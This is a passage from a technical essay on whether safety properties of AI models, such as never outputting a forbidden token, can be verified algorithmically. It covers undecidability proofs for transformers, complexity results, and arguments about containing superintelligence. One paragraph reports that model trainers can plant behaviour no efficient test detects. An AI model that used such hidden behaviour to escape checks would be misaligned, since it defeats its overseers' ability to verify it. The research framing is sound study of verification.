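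How much a restriction matters therefore depends on the task. The DELETE rule needs a write-once flag, and the version with REVOKE needs a flag that the model can overwrite, so even a fairly weak model could follow either. But if a user keeps swapping the names of five files and then asks the file assistant to delete the one now called "draft", finding the right file is the same problem as the five cups. The assistant would need a recurrent layer that can swap values, enough written steps, or a file system it can check.

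## Why a model that always halts can still be impossible to verify

Transformers without chain of thought halt on every input, and so do recurrent networks that take one step per token. The usual proof of Rice's theorem does not apply to these models because it needs programs that may run forever, but it does not follow that an algorithm can check every model that always halts. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), which expands a 2024 preprint by Melo and colleagues, argues that an algorithm can do so for AI systems in general.

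### The argument from halting

The argument starts from a judge, a function J(*i*, *o*) that returns true if the output *o* is acceptable for the input *i*. A program is aligned if the judge approves its output on every input. For the file assistant, J would return false if *o* is DELETE and *i* contains no CONFIRM. Melo and colleagues assume that somebody has already written the judge, which sets aside the problem of putting human values into a formula. They then make three claims:

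1. No algorithm can decide, for every AI program, whether the program is aligned.
2. The difficulty arises because some programs never halt.
3. If a system is certain to halt, its alignment and its other properties are decidable.

The first claim is Rice's theorem applied to the judge. Melo and colleagues also argue for the claim directly, using a program that runs the supposed verifier on its own code and then behaves in a way that makes the verdict false, much like program D in the halting problem proof.

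Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues had already published a similar result in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). They show that the function Harm(R, D), which would decide whether the program R harms people when it runs on the data D, is not computable. Their proof is the usual one for Rice's theorem, with a harmful act in place of DELETE. They assume that a superintelligence could simulate any Turing machine and would take the state of the world as its input, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it.

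Alfonseca and colleagues prove less than they claim in their title. They require a containment algorithm to stop every harmful program and allow every harmless one, so their proof does not rule out a cautious algorithm that stops every harmful program and some harmless ones too. They also reject restricting the programs, arguing that problems such as epidemics and climate change call for Turing-complete languages. They give no proof of this, and matklad's tiny language, which can express almost every practical algorithm without being Turing-complete, counts against it.

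Melo and colleagues are more hopeful about restriction. In their view, the trouble is that a judge cannot assess an output that never comes. This can happen with an agent that calls a model in a loop. They therefore propose that every system should be certain to reach a final state. A counter could stop the system after a set number of steps, or its goals could include a penalty for time:

U(*t*, *s*) = R(*s*) − C(*t*)

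Here R(*s*) is the reward for reaching the state *s*, and C(*t*) is a penalty that grows with the time *t* until it exceeds any possible reward. The counter is safer because the penalty makes a system halt only if the system maximises U, and the verifier was supposed to find out whether the system pursues the goal its designers chose.

Melo and colleagues claim only that some algorithm could check whether a system that always halts is aligned, not that halting makes the system aligned or that the check would be quick.

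### When halting is enough

Whether the third claim is true depends on how many inputs the verifier has to cover. Alfonseca and colleagues' function Harm takes one program and one input. If the harm depends only on the program's output, a guarantee that the program halts is enough to answer the question, because anyone can run it in isolation and look at the result.

A judge, however, has to approve the output for every input. If the inputs have a fixed length, a computer could in principle try them all, and Melo and colleagues mention 2^80 as an example of a tractable limit. There are 2^80 different ten-byte inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need about 38 million years to test them all.

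A fixed limit on running time has the same effect as a limit on input length. A program that always stops within a million steps can read at most a million symbols, so its behaviour depends on finitely many cases. The counter that Melo and colleagues propose can impose such a limit, and the third claim is correct for systems that have this limit.

But a program can also be certain to halt without a fixed limit on its running time, if longer inputs take longer. Theorists model transformers this way, and the third claim fails for such programs. For example, the programs in matklad's language that simulate a Turing machine for *n* steps always halt, but no algorithm can decide which of them ever output DELETE.

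A fixed-depth transformer has too few layers to simulate *n* steps of a computation, but it can check one that someone else has written out, which is easier.

### Checking a record of a computation

One rule halves an even number and replaces an odd number *k* with 3*k* + 1. Starting from 27, it gives 82, 41, 124 and so on, and reaches 1 after 111 steps. A checker for this rule accepts a list of numbers only if the list starts with 27, each number follows from the one before it, and the last number is 1. The checker always halts. Whoever writes the list does the long computation, so the checker only compares neighbours and could make all the comparisons at the same time. But whether it accepts any list at all depends on whether the run from 27 ever reaches 1.

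The same method works for any Turing machine if the list contains snapshots of the tape instead of numbers. Each step changes the tape only around the head, so the checker can again compare each snapshot with the one before it, square by square. The checker accepts only complete records of a run that halts, so if the machine never halts, the checker accepts nothing. An algorithm that decided emptiness for all checkers of this kind would therefore solve the halting problem.

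A class of models can be impossible to verify even if none of its members could carry out a given computation, as long as they can check a finished record of it, however long.

### Tiles in a transformer

Sälzer and colleagues used this idea in 2024 to prove that emptiness is undecidable for a class of transformer encoders. Their records consist of tiles. A tiling system specifies a finite set of tile types, which pairs may stand side by side, which pairs may stand one above the other, and which tiles must come first and last. The tiles fill a triangle, and the transformer receives them row by row as one long text. Here the numbers show each tile's place in the text:

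```
0
1 2
3 4 5
6 7 8 9
```

No algorithm can decide, for every tiling system, whether a triangle of some size obeys all the rules. This is because a row of tiles can represent a Turing machine's tape, and the row below it can represent the tape one step later. Each row is one tile longer than the one above because the head can reach at most one new square per step.

To check the rules, the transformer has to recover the triangle from the text. The code for position *i* includes *i* and the sum 0 + 1 + … + *i*. These sums (0, 1, 3, 6 and so on) are the positions where the rows begin, and the first two layers use them to compute each tile's row and column. With tiles, rows and columns all numbered from 0, tile 4 is in row 2, which begins at tile 3, so its column is 1.

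In the third layer, three attention heads fetch the tiles that each position needs for comparison:

- One head attends to the previous tile. The first tile has no predecessor, so the head attends to that tile itself, which marks the start of the text.
- Another attends to the next tile, which allows the model to check the side-by-side pairs and to find the end of the text.
- A third attends to the tile directly below. From row *r*, this tile is always *r* + 1 places further on, so below tile 4 is tile 7.

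The feed-forward network at each position then compares the tiles with the permitted pairs. The fourth layer gathers the results at the last position, and the model accepts if no check has failed. It accepts at least one text if and only if the tiling system has a solution.

All the numbers in this construction grow only polynomially with the length of the text, so logarithmic precision is enough. In a text of a million tiles, for example, the largest sum is about 5 × 10¹¹, which fits into 39 bits. Emptiness is therefore undecidable even for log-precision encoders of fixed depth, so no algorithm can verify them all. This holds even though these models cannot solve any problem outside TC0 and, if TC0 differs from NC1, cannot follow five cups through a shuffle.

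This proof relies on hard attention and a custom position code. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether the result also holds for softmax attention, but later work showed that it does.

### An equation written in token counts

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that emptiness is undecidable for C-RASP, a small language for counting and comparing tokens. A C-RASP program can count the positions up to the current one that satisfy a condition, add and subtract such counts, and compare the result with a fixed number, but it cannot multiply one count by another.

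The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which is to decide whether a given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no algorithm can do this for every equation. For each equation, Yang and colleagues construct a C-RASP program that accepts a text if and only if the text encodes a solution.

They begin by splitting the equation into small ones of the forms *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* · *y* = *z*, with no letter occurring twice in the same small equation. For example, *x*² + 1 = *w* becomes

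*e* = 0, *x* + *e* = *y*, *x* · *y* = *z*, *o* = 1, *z* + *o* = *w*

where *y* is a copy of *x*. In the text, the value of a variable is the number of times its letter appears. For *o* = 1, the program requires one *o* and nothing else. For *z* + *o* = *w*, it requires as many *w*'s as there are *z*'s and *o*'s together. C-RASP can check both directly.

Since C-RASP cannot multiply, a text for *x* · *y* = *z* has to lay out the product in equal groups. For 2 · 3 = 6 it looks like this, with spaces added for readability:

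```
xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY
```

There is one group for each *y*, and each group has as many *z*'s as there are *x*'s at the start. The text therefore contains two *x*'s, three *y*'s and six *z*'s. The capital letters are separate tokens that do not count towards the values of *y* and *z*. They are there because a C-RASP count covers the whole text so far and cannot restart at zero for each group. Once the *Z*'s have cancelled out the *z*'s of the earlier groups, the difference between the two counts is the number of *z*'s in the current group:

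| Position | *z*'s so far | *Z*'s so far | Difference | Required difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First *y* | 2 | 0 | 2 | Number of *x*'s (2) |
| First *Y* | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Second *y* | 4 | 2 | 2 | Number of *x*'s (2) |
| Second *Y* | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Third *y* | 6 | 4 | 2 | Number of *x*'s (2) |
| Third *Y* | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

If the second group had three *z*'s, the difference at the second *y* would be 5 − 2 = 3, and the program would reject the text.

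Similar comparisons enforce the order of the letters. At every position, the number of *y*'s so far must equal the number of *Y*'s or exceed it by one, so the two letters alternate. A *z* may appear only where these counts are equal, a *Z* only where there is one more *y* than *Y*'s, and the *x*'s only at the start.

Finally, the texts for the small equations follow one another, with dollar signs between them. By counting dollar signs, the program can tell the blocks apart, and it requires each letter to appear equally often in every block that uses it. For *x* = 1, a text that encodes a solution of *x*² + 1 = *w* is

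```
$ xy $ xzyZY $ o $ zoww
```

The block before the first dollar sign is empty because *e* = 0. The last block has two *w*'s, which matches 1² + 1 = 2. If an equation has no solution, its program accepts nothing.

Two layers of counting are enough to make verification impossible in general. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any deeper C-RASP program into a two-layer program that accepts at least one text if and only if the deeper program does. The input to the two-layer program includes the deeper program's intermediate results as extra labels, so the two-layer program only has to check them, as with the written record above.

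Emptiness is undecidable for two-layer C-RASP programs and for the two-layer transformers that correspond to them. These transformers have no positional encodings, and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. They use softmax with rounded weights, with logarithmic precision inside attention and fixed precision everywhere else.

The result also limits what testing can achieve. No computable formula can give, for each size of model, an input length by which any violation must show up. If one did, testing all inputs up to that length would decide emptiness, which the result rules out. The shortest input that makes a small model output DELETE can therefore be extraordinarily long.

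All this requires a model that can detect whether two counts are exactly equal, however long the text is. In a text of a million tokens, 500,000 and 500,001 occurrences differ by only a millionth of the length, so some component has to turn this tiny difference into a clear yes or no. Rounding can do this, and so can layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector. Yang and colleagues suggest that this requirement explains why Izzo, Nichani and Lee could prove computable bounds for certain two-layer transformers whose components respond only gradually.

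### Multiplying without word order

Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Counting Power of Transformers* that emptiness is undecidable for an even simpler model. Their transformers have no positional encodings, and every position attends to the whole input, so reordering the tokens does not change the result. Emptiness is undecidable with two attention layers but decidable with one.

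Unlike C-RASP, these models can multiply counts, which they do by averaging. Take a text with two *x*'s, three *y*'s and six *z*'s in any order, plus an end marker, which makes 12 tokens. An attention head that gives every position the same weight computes the share of *x*'s, 2/12 = 1/6. The model keeps this number at the three *y*'s and replaces it with 0 everywhere else. A head in the second layer averages the result over all 12 positions:

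(3 × 1/6) / 12 = 1/24

This is the product 2 · 3 divided by 12². To put *z* on the same scale, the model keeps the share of *z*'s, 6/12, at the single end marker and averages again, giving (1/2)/12 = 1/24. The two averages are equal exactly when *x* · *y* = *z*.

The feed-forward network can make the replacement without multiplying. If *u* is between 0 and 1 and *v* is either 0 or 1, then max(0, *u* − (1 − *v*)) equals *u* when *v* is 1, and equals 0 when *v* is 0.

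The first attention layer provides the shares and the second provides products of two counts. This is enough because any polynomial equation can be split into equations that multiply at most two variables at a time. Softmax gives equal weights when all the scores are the same, so the proof also covers softmax encoders, provided the arithmetic is exact or has logarithmic precision.

Sälzer and colleagues also tested whether softmax encoders can learn such properties by training small models to decide whether the number of *b*'s in a text is at most the *k*-th power of the number of *a*'s. For *k* from 1 to 5, accuracy was about 99% on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94% on texts of 501 to 1,000 letters. The undecidability proof relies on weights that give the exact answer at every length. Such weights exist, but these experiments do not suggest that training finds them.

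### Whether a general system can be certified

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no AI system can be both general and certifiably safe, whereas Melo and colleagues think that halting is enough.

In a direct reply to Melo and colleagues, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check any one finite configuration of hardware, but objects that a guarantee must cover finite configurations of every size. Trakhtenbrot's theorem of 1950 shows that no algorithm can decide whether a logical formula is true in every finite structure. The proof again uses records, through a formula describing a grid that contains a Turing machine's complete run. Such a grid exists if and only if the machine halts. The objection holds for configurations of unlimited size, but the owner of a particular computer needs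 a guarantee only for the configurations that computer can reach.

Gumbau Mezquita's other main result concerns systems that rewrite their own code. Under mild conditions, if an update rule turns some safe programs into unsafe ones, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the update changes its safety. This is Rice's theorem applied to updates. Gumbau Mezquita infers that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing.

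This does not follow. Call a program safe if it always gives an output and never outputs DELETE. Suppose the update adds 2 to every number the program outputs, except that an output of 1 becomes DELETE. The theorem applies to this update rule. But a program that outputs 2 on every input will output 4 after the first update, then 6, then 8. Its behaviour never stops changing, but it is easy to prove that it stays safe.

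Gumbau Mezquita defines a "general" system as one that is Turing-complete and capable of unrestricted self-modification. Under this definition, the conflict between generality and certification is little more than Rice's theorem, and it doesn't apply to useful systems that lack one of the two features. However, lacking both features doesn't make a class of models verifiable. Two-layer transformers are neither Turing-complete nor self-modifying, but emptiness is still undecidable for them.

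### What undecidability leaves open

Guaranteed halting helps a verifier in one way. If the model gives a forbidden output on some input, or fails to give a required one, someone who tries all inputs in order of length will eventually find the violation. This is not true of arbitrary programs, because no test can distinguish a program that will never answer from one that will answer later.

It follows that any reliable proof system whose proofs a computer can check lacks a safety proof for some safe models. If such a system contained a proof for every two-layer transformer that never outputs DELETE, an algorithm could search simultaneously for a proof and for an input that makes the model output DELETE, and one of the searches would always succeed. Emptiness would then be decidable, which it is not. The theorems give no reason to think that trained models are often among the safe models without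 proofs.

A proof may well exist for a particular model. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of prediction with busy beavers, the Turing machines that, for a given number of states, write the most symbols before halting. No algorithm can identify them in general. Their 2021 paper mentioned about 40 five-state machines that researchers believed would run forever but had not been able to prove would do so. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which five-state machines halt, with a proof checked by computer. These machines are tiny compared with a language model, but the collaboration settled every one of them even though the general problem is undecidable.

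A verifier can also leave some models undecided, and Sälzer and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out such incomplete methods. For example, a verifier could use the sizes of the weights to calculate an upper bound on DELETE's score and a lower bound on some other token's score. If the upper bound is below the lower bound, the model never outputs DELETE. Otherwise, the verifier gives no verdict. This method is sound and always stops, but it would fail to certify many safe models.

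Melo and colleagues recommend building systems together with their proofs. Designers would start from parts that provably have the desired property and combine them only in ways that preserve it. For instance, if two models never output DELETE, a system that always passes on one of their two answers never outputs it either. Designers can also add a filter that applies the judge to every output. These methods can produce infinitely many systems, none of which needs a general verifier.

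Gumbau Mezquita discusses a related method called proof-carrying code, in which a system must attach a proof of safety before it acts. Checking a finished proof is quick, but the system cannot take a safe action if the proof would be too complex for the checker. Melo and colleagues include no experiments in their paper and leave applying their method to language models for future work.

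## Where verification is decidable, and what it costs

An automatic verifier that is sound, complete and sure to stop can exist only for a class of models whose emptiness problem is decidable. These classes include some realistic models, such as transformers without chain of thought that store each number in a fixed number of bits, as real chips do. But decidability only guarantees an algorithm that eventually stops with the right answer. For several of these classes, theorists have proved that every such algorithm takes at least exponential time on some models.

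### Restrictions and their cost

The table gives the computational complexity of the emptiness problem in terms of the size of the model's description. For an automaton, this is the list of states and transitions, and for a network it is mainly the weights.

| Restriction | Decidable? | Complexity of emptiness | Have theorists ruled out a polynomial-time algorithm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton with all its states listed | Yes | Polynomial time | No, one exists |
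| Recurrent network with fixed precision | Yes | In PSPACE | No |
| Feed-forward ReLU network | Yes | NP-complete | Only if P ≠ NP |
| Transformer with a limit on input length, written in tally marks | Yes | NP-complete | Only if P ≠ NP |
| Transformer with a limit on input length, written in binary | Yes | NEXPTIME-complete | Yes |
| Transformer encoder with fixed-width arithmetic and regularly repeating position codes | Yes | In NEXPTIME | No |
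| Transformer encoder with fixed-width arithmetic and any position codes | Yes | NEXPTIME-hard | Yes |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer whose heads look in one direction and take the farthest match | Yes | In NEXPTIME | No |
| Unique-hard-attention transformer in general | Yes | EXPSPACE-complete | Yes |

A fixed-precision recurrent network corresponds to an automaton with far too many states to list, but a verifier can guess one path through it token by token, storing only the current state and the number of steps so far. Savitch's theorem (1970) turns this guessing into a systematic search that needs at most the square of the memory, so the memory stays polynomial, though the search may take exponential time.

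A feed-forward network takes a fixed number of input values instead of a sequence. Its neurons usually apply the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If we know which neurons output 0 on an input that violates the property being checked, we can find such an input by solving a set of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time. But 300 neurons allow 2^300 combinations of zero and nonzero outputs. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a violating input exists is NP-complete.

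For transformers with a limit on input length, Sälzer and colleagues found that the difficulty of verification depends on whether the limit is written in tally marks or in binary, the same split that Bournez and colleagues found for repeated networks. A text that the model accepts proves that such a text exists, and anyone can check it by running the model. But a limit written in binary can allow a text exponentially longer than the description of the problem.

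A deployed model is closer to the case where the length limit is written in tally marks. A window of 256,000 tokens is short compared with the description of a model with 7 billion weights, so writing the limit this way would hardly lengthen the problem. Any violation that fits in the window is therefore easy to check once found.

Without a length limit, fixed-width arithmetic has a similar effect, because it forces the position codes to repeat. Sälzer and colleagues give an upper bound of NEXPTIME for encoders whose codes repeat regularly, as common codes do. For arbitrary codes, they prove that the problem is NEXPTIME-hard.

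The hardest verification problem in the table comes from Bergsträßer and colleagues. In their unique-hard-attention transformers, a mask can restrict a head to earlier or to later positions, and if several positions tie for the highest score, the head copies either the leftmost or the rightmost. The model has no other information about word order. Verifying these transformers can take exponential memory, even though they cannot compute parity.

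### A four-bit counter

A small model can have an enormous shortest accepted input. Bergsträßer and colleagues illustrate this with a model that accepts only texts of this form:

```
0000 a # 0001 b # 0010 c # 0011 b # … # 1111 b #
```

Each block contains a four-digit binary number, a letter and a # sign. The numbers must count from 0000 to 1111 without a gap. The letters must follow a list of permitted pairs, in which *b* may follow *a* or *c*, and *a* or *c* may follow *b*.

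The model makes its checks at the # signs. A head that gives all earlier positions the same score and takes the rightmost one copies the token immediately before it, so a few layers of such heads can bring a block's digits and letter to its # sign. Another head then attends to the previous # sign, where the digits of the previous block are available. The model compares the two numbers to check that the second is one more than the first. Some digit must have changed from 0 to 1, every digit to its right from 1 to 0, and every digit to its left must be the same. For example, when 0111 is followed by 1000, the leftmost digit becomes 1 and the other three become 0.

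The model checks the letters with a similar comparison. It also requires the first number to be 0000 and the last to be 1111. Since it rejects every text that skips a number, the shortest text it accepts has all 16 blocks, or 96 tokens.

With *N* digits instead of four, the model's size grows only polynomially in *N*, but the shortest text it accepts has 2^*N* blocks of *N* + 2 tokens each. For 30 digits, that is about 34 billion tokens. Someone who tested this model on every text of up to a billion tokens would never see it accept one.

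### From exponential to doubly exponential

The numbers can also serve as addresses. If each block holds one cell of a grid, its number gives the cell's column, and the count restarts at zero with each new row. The model can then compare each cell with the one above it.

Bergsträßer and colleagues fill the grid with tiles that record a Turing machine's run, but an ordinary counter shows the same effect. With two-digit addresses there are four columns, and the first five rows are:

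```
column:   00   01   10   11
          0    0    0    0*
          0    0    0*   1*
          0    0    1    0*
          0    0*   1*   1*
          0    1    0    0*
```

A star marks a digit that flips in the next row, and unstarred digits stay the same. The rightmost digit always has a star, and any other digit has one exactly when the digit to its right is a starred 1. Each row is therefore one larger than the row above it. The model reads the rows as a single text, which begins `00 0 # 01 0 # 10 0 # 11 0* #`.

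The model checks the stars by comparing neighbouring blocks. To check the digits, it has to find the most recent block with the same address. If we write each address with −1 in place of 0, the dot product of a query and a key is *N* when two *N*-digit addresses are equal and at most *N* − 2 when they differ. Equal addresses therefore get the highest score, and the head picks the rightmost match, which is the cell directly above.

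If the model requires a first row of 0s and a last row of 1s, the shortest accepted text has 16 rows and 256 tokens. With *N*-digit addresses there are 2^*N* columns and 2^(2^*N*) rows:

| Digits in an address | Columns | Rows | Tokens in the shortest accepted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,536 | 6,291,456 |
| 9 | 512 | about 10^154 | more than 10^157 |

The rows can also hold the tape of any Turing machine that uses up to 2^*N* squares. The model then accepts some text exactly when the machine accepts, so a method for deciding emptiness for these models could solve every problem in EXPSPACE. Exponential memory is also enough to decide emptiness. Bergsträßer and colleagues translate each model into a temporal-logic formula that is at most exponentially longer, and deciding emptiness for such a formula takes memory polynomial in its length.

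The proof depends on finding the most recent match. It still works if every head attends only backwards, as in a language model, provided that ties go to the rightmost position. If ties always go to the leftmost position, a head can find column 01 in the first row but not in the row just above, and the problem's complexity drops to NEXPTIME. With this restriction, the file assistant could follow the original DELETE rule but not the version with REVOKE.

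### Why a weak model can cost more

Expressive power concerns which languages some model in a class can recognise, however large that model has to be. The cost of verification depends on how much a *small* model can do. Theorists call this succinctness: how small a description of a given language can be in one formalism compared with another. Bergsträßer and colleagues compare unique-hard-attention transformers with three alternatives:

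- **Finite automata** can need doubly exponentially larger descriptions. An automaton that accepts anything accepts some text no longer than its number of states, because a shortest path never visits a state twice. For the counter with nine-digit addresses, an automaton would need more than 10^157 states.
- **Recurrent networks** with fixed precision can need exponentially larger descriptions. A state of *b* bits allows 2^*b* different states, so *b* must be at least 2^*N*. With 30-digit addresses, the state would take up at least 128 MiB.
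- **Temporal-logic formulas** can also need to be exponentially longer, because the shortest text that satisfies a formula is at most exponential in the formula's length. Conversely, every formula has an equivalent transformer that is only polynomially larger.

The recurrent network needs a large state because it must store the whole previous row. The transformer can look the row up in the text, so it doesn't need to be any larger.

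The more expressive class can be easier to verify, so a designer who wants a verifiable model should not assume that a less expressive architecture is better. Recurrent networks with fixed precision can compute parity and track five cups as they are shuffled, which these transformers cannot, but deciding whether such a network accepts any input (the emptiness problem) takes only polynomial memory.

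Deciding whether two of these transformers accept exactly the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. An engineer would face this problem after compressing a model if the compressed version had to behave identically to the original.

Bergsträßer and colleagues proved these results for hard attention and left open how succinct fixed-precision softmax transformers are. Their transformers are at least as expressive as the softmax ones.

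### What decidability buys for learning

Decidability also affects whether finitely many examples are enough to determine what a model has learned. Suppose we know that some program of size at most *c* produced the labels in our training data. If two programs of that size agree on every short text but differ on a long one, we cannot tell from short examples which program produced the labels. The *length complexity* is the smallest length *f*(*c*) such that any two programs of size at most *c* that label some text differently also do so on a text no longer than *f*(*c*). A learner that can compute an upper bound on *f*(*c*) can stop after studying all texts up to that length, certain of how to label texts of any length.

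Chen, Ma and Li showed in 2025 that such a bound is computable exactly when an algorithm can decide whether two programs recognise the same language. For C-RASP, this is equivalent to deciding emptiness. Yang and colleagues concluded that neither two-layer C-RASP nor the transformers that correspond to it have a computable bound, because the emptiness problem for two-layer C-RASP is undecidable.

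They also found a useful fragment that does have one, called positive C-RASP. Its programs can add counts and compare the sum with a fixed number, but they cannot subtract one count from another. A program can therefore check for at least three CONFIRMs, but not for equal numbers of *x*'s and *y*'s. Once a count has passed the largest number in the program, further tokens of that kind make no difference. Yang and colleagues prove that this fragment recognises the same languages as transformers that round to fixed precision everywhere, including inside attention.

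For the positive fragment, the length complexity is exponential in the size of the program. The proof turns each count into nested statements about the past. For example, "at least three *a*'s" becomes "an *a*, before it another *a*, and before that another". A threshold of a million takes only 20 binary digits to write but a million nested statements, so the resulting formula may be exponentially longer than the program. If any text satisfies such a formula, so does some text whose length is polynomial in the length of the formula, and therefore at most exponential in the size of the program. Exponential length is sometimes necessary, because a program can require exactly a million *a*'s and nothing else.

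Testing these models can in principle amount to proof, because a fixed-precision transformer that obeys the DELETE rule on every text up to the length bound obeys it on all texts. In practice, there are far too many texts to try.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, October 2026) derives more explicit bounds for fixed-precision softmax transformers without position codes. The argument uses the fact that whatever such a model stores about the text stays available to all later positions. An automaton for the disagreement between two models can therefore stay in a state but never return to one it has left. If it can change state at most *C* times, two models that agree on all texts up to length *C* agree on every text.

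Henry and colleagues give two upper bounds on *C* and use the smaller. One is the binomial coefficient

(*rL* + *v* choose *v*)

where *L* is the number of layers, *v* is the size of the vocabulary and *r* is a constant that depends on the number format. Even with *r* = 1, a model with 40 layers and 50,000 tokens gives about 10^140. The other bound contains the number of representable values raised to the power *d* + 1, where *d* is the length of a head's vectors. With 8-bit numbers and *d* = 64, this factor alone is about 10^156. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds predict rates of growth, not yet realistic figures for particular models.

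These rates affect how many training examples are needed. Suppose the alphabet has two letters, *C* is 20, and the training texts are random. Texts shorter than 20 letters give no guarantee for longer ones. At length 20, the guarantee takes about a million times as many examples as it would if every example were informative, because only one random text in 2^20 is sure to get through the whole chain. At length 40, at least half the texts are sure to, so the guarantee takes at most twice as many examples as it would if all were informative. Doubling the length therefore reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about half a million.

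Henry and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers on three kinds of task: detecting a given number of alternating blocks of letters, detecting that every letter of an alphabet has appeared, and listing which letters have followed the current one so far. Learning more complex targets took more and longer training texts. When the models were tested on texts five times as long as the training texts, using longer training examples could make up for having far fewer of them. Model size mattered relatively little.

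Their guarantee bounds the error rate on random texts, assuming a learner that tries random weights until a model fits all the examples. It does not prove the DELETE rule, because a model with a very low error rate may still output DELETE on the few texts an attacker would choose.

### Which hardness is proved

The entries for NEXPTIME-hard and EXPSPACE-complete problems rest on the hierarchy theorems, not on any conjecture. These theorems show that a computer with substantially more time or memory can solve more problems. The proof for memory reuses the halting problem argument. An exponential-memory program takes the text of any polynomial-memory program, runs that program on its own text, and outputs the opposite answer.

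No polynomial-memory program can solve an EXPSPACE-complete problem. A program needs at least one step for each memory cell it uses, so no polynomial-time program can solve one either. This would remain true even if P = NP. However, the stronger claim by Bergsträßer and colleagues, that verification takes doubly exponential time, depends on standard conjectures.

For feed-forward networks, and for length limits written in tally marks, the claim that verification is hard depends on P ≠ NP. Until October 2026, researchers could estimate the time required more precisely by using the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. Under that hypothesis, if a formula with *n* variables translates into a network with about *n* neurons, verifying the network also takes time exponential in *n*. Arguments of this form no longer have support, although their conclusions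 may still be true, as Computational Complexity notes.

OpenAI's algorithm takes time of about 2 to the power of a constant times

*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)

Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation of ETH. An internal Claude model discovered it, and it also has a computer-checked proof. According to Cook (2026), a simpler refutation followed within about a month, in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

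The refutation changes little for anyone verifying a model. 3-SAT is still NP-complete, and the hierarchy theorems are unaffected. The speed-up also depends on the number of variables, which translation into 3-SAT can greatly increase. According to the Computational Complexity post, this is why the algorithm offers nothing new for problems such as Travelling Salesman. A transformer with 7 billion weights performs roughly 2 × 10^15 multiplications on a text of 256,000 tokens, and a direct translation needs new variables for each multiplication. Trying every possible text would involve far fewer unknown bits.

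OpenAI's algorithm also doesn't help with formulas of practical size. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider used the settings in OpenAI's paper to calculate that even the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility unless the formula has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a formula that large.

### Constant depth and cryptography

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that fixing the number of layers makes a function easy to analyse in ordinary cases. A pseudorandom function has a secret key, and without it nobody can distinguish the function in polynomial time from one with random outputs, even by requesting its output on any inputs they choose. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but some candidates that have resisted attack are in TC0.

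Moni Naor and Omer Reingold constructed the best-known example. The key consists of numbers *a*₀ to *aₙ*, the input consists of bits *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and the output is

*f*(*x*) = *g*^(*a*₀ · *a*₁^*x*₁ · … · *aₙ*^*xₙ*) mod *p*

where *g* and *p* are fixed. The exponent is the product of *a*₀ and those *aᵢ* whose input bit is 1. TC0 circuits can multiply *n* numbers, so they can compute this product. They can then obtain the power of *g* by multiplying together the right numbers from a stored list *g*, *g*², *g*⁴ and so on. Every step has constant depth, but if a standard assumption related to discrete logarithms holds, the outputs reveal no usable pattern.

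If a transformer computes such a function, an examiner cannot efficiently predict what it will do on other inputs by watching its outputs. A verifier can also read the weights, but no known general method makes good use of them. Checking emptiness for a circuit with *n* input bits means deciding whether any input makes it output 1. *Extend the nontrivial-SAT frontier past ACC0∘THR*, an entry in an online catalogue of open problems last checked on 10 August 2026, lists no algorithm for polynomial-size, depth-three TC0 circuits that is significantly faster than trying all 2^*n* inputs.

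A general verifier for shallow circuits would be a breakthrough even if it were only modestly faster than exhaustive search. Ryan Williams developed a method by which a speed-up of more than any polynomial factor would prove that TC0 circuits cannot solve every problem in NQP, a class somewhat larger than NP. Theorists have been looking for such a proof for years.

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant behaviour that no efficient test will detect, even if the examiner has full access to the model.

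### Trained models and worst cases

Every hardness result in the table is about the worst models in a class, which developers do not normally try to build. The EXPSPACE proof relies on a transformer that matches addresses exactly across an astronomically long text, and training seems unlikely to produce one by accident. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers generalized from 50 tokens to 150, or from 40 to 500, but did worse on longer texts, although suitable weights existed for every length. 3-SAT is also often easier in practice than in the worst case.

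This is a good reason to keep trying to verify trained models, but they may still be hard to verify. If a transformer stops counting correctly after 500 tokens, a verifier must also cover its output on longer texts. The verifier cannot replace the model with the intended algorithm, because the two differ on inputs beyond the range of the training data. A model that counts imperfectly may be more complicated to describe than a perfect counter.

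The hard cases are also built from ordinary ingredients. Looking up an earlier occurrence of the current token is a common and useful skill in transformers, and one of Henry and colleagues' tasks trains a version of it. Trained models do seem to lack perfect accuracy at extreme lengths. Bergsträßer and colleagues say the evidence is mixed on whether training can find succinct transformers. They also note that verification tools have made substantial progress with feed-forward networks, but that transformers remain largely out of reach.

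For the DELETE rule, the owner needs a proof for one particular model, so knowing that most models are easy to verify is not enough. That knowledge also doesn't help if somebody chose the weights to hide something. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for subclasses of transformers that cannot encode large counters. Anyone who built a model in such a subclass would know before training that the cases that take the most computation to verify could not arise.

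## Restricted models that have been verified or read in practice

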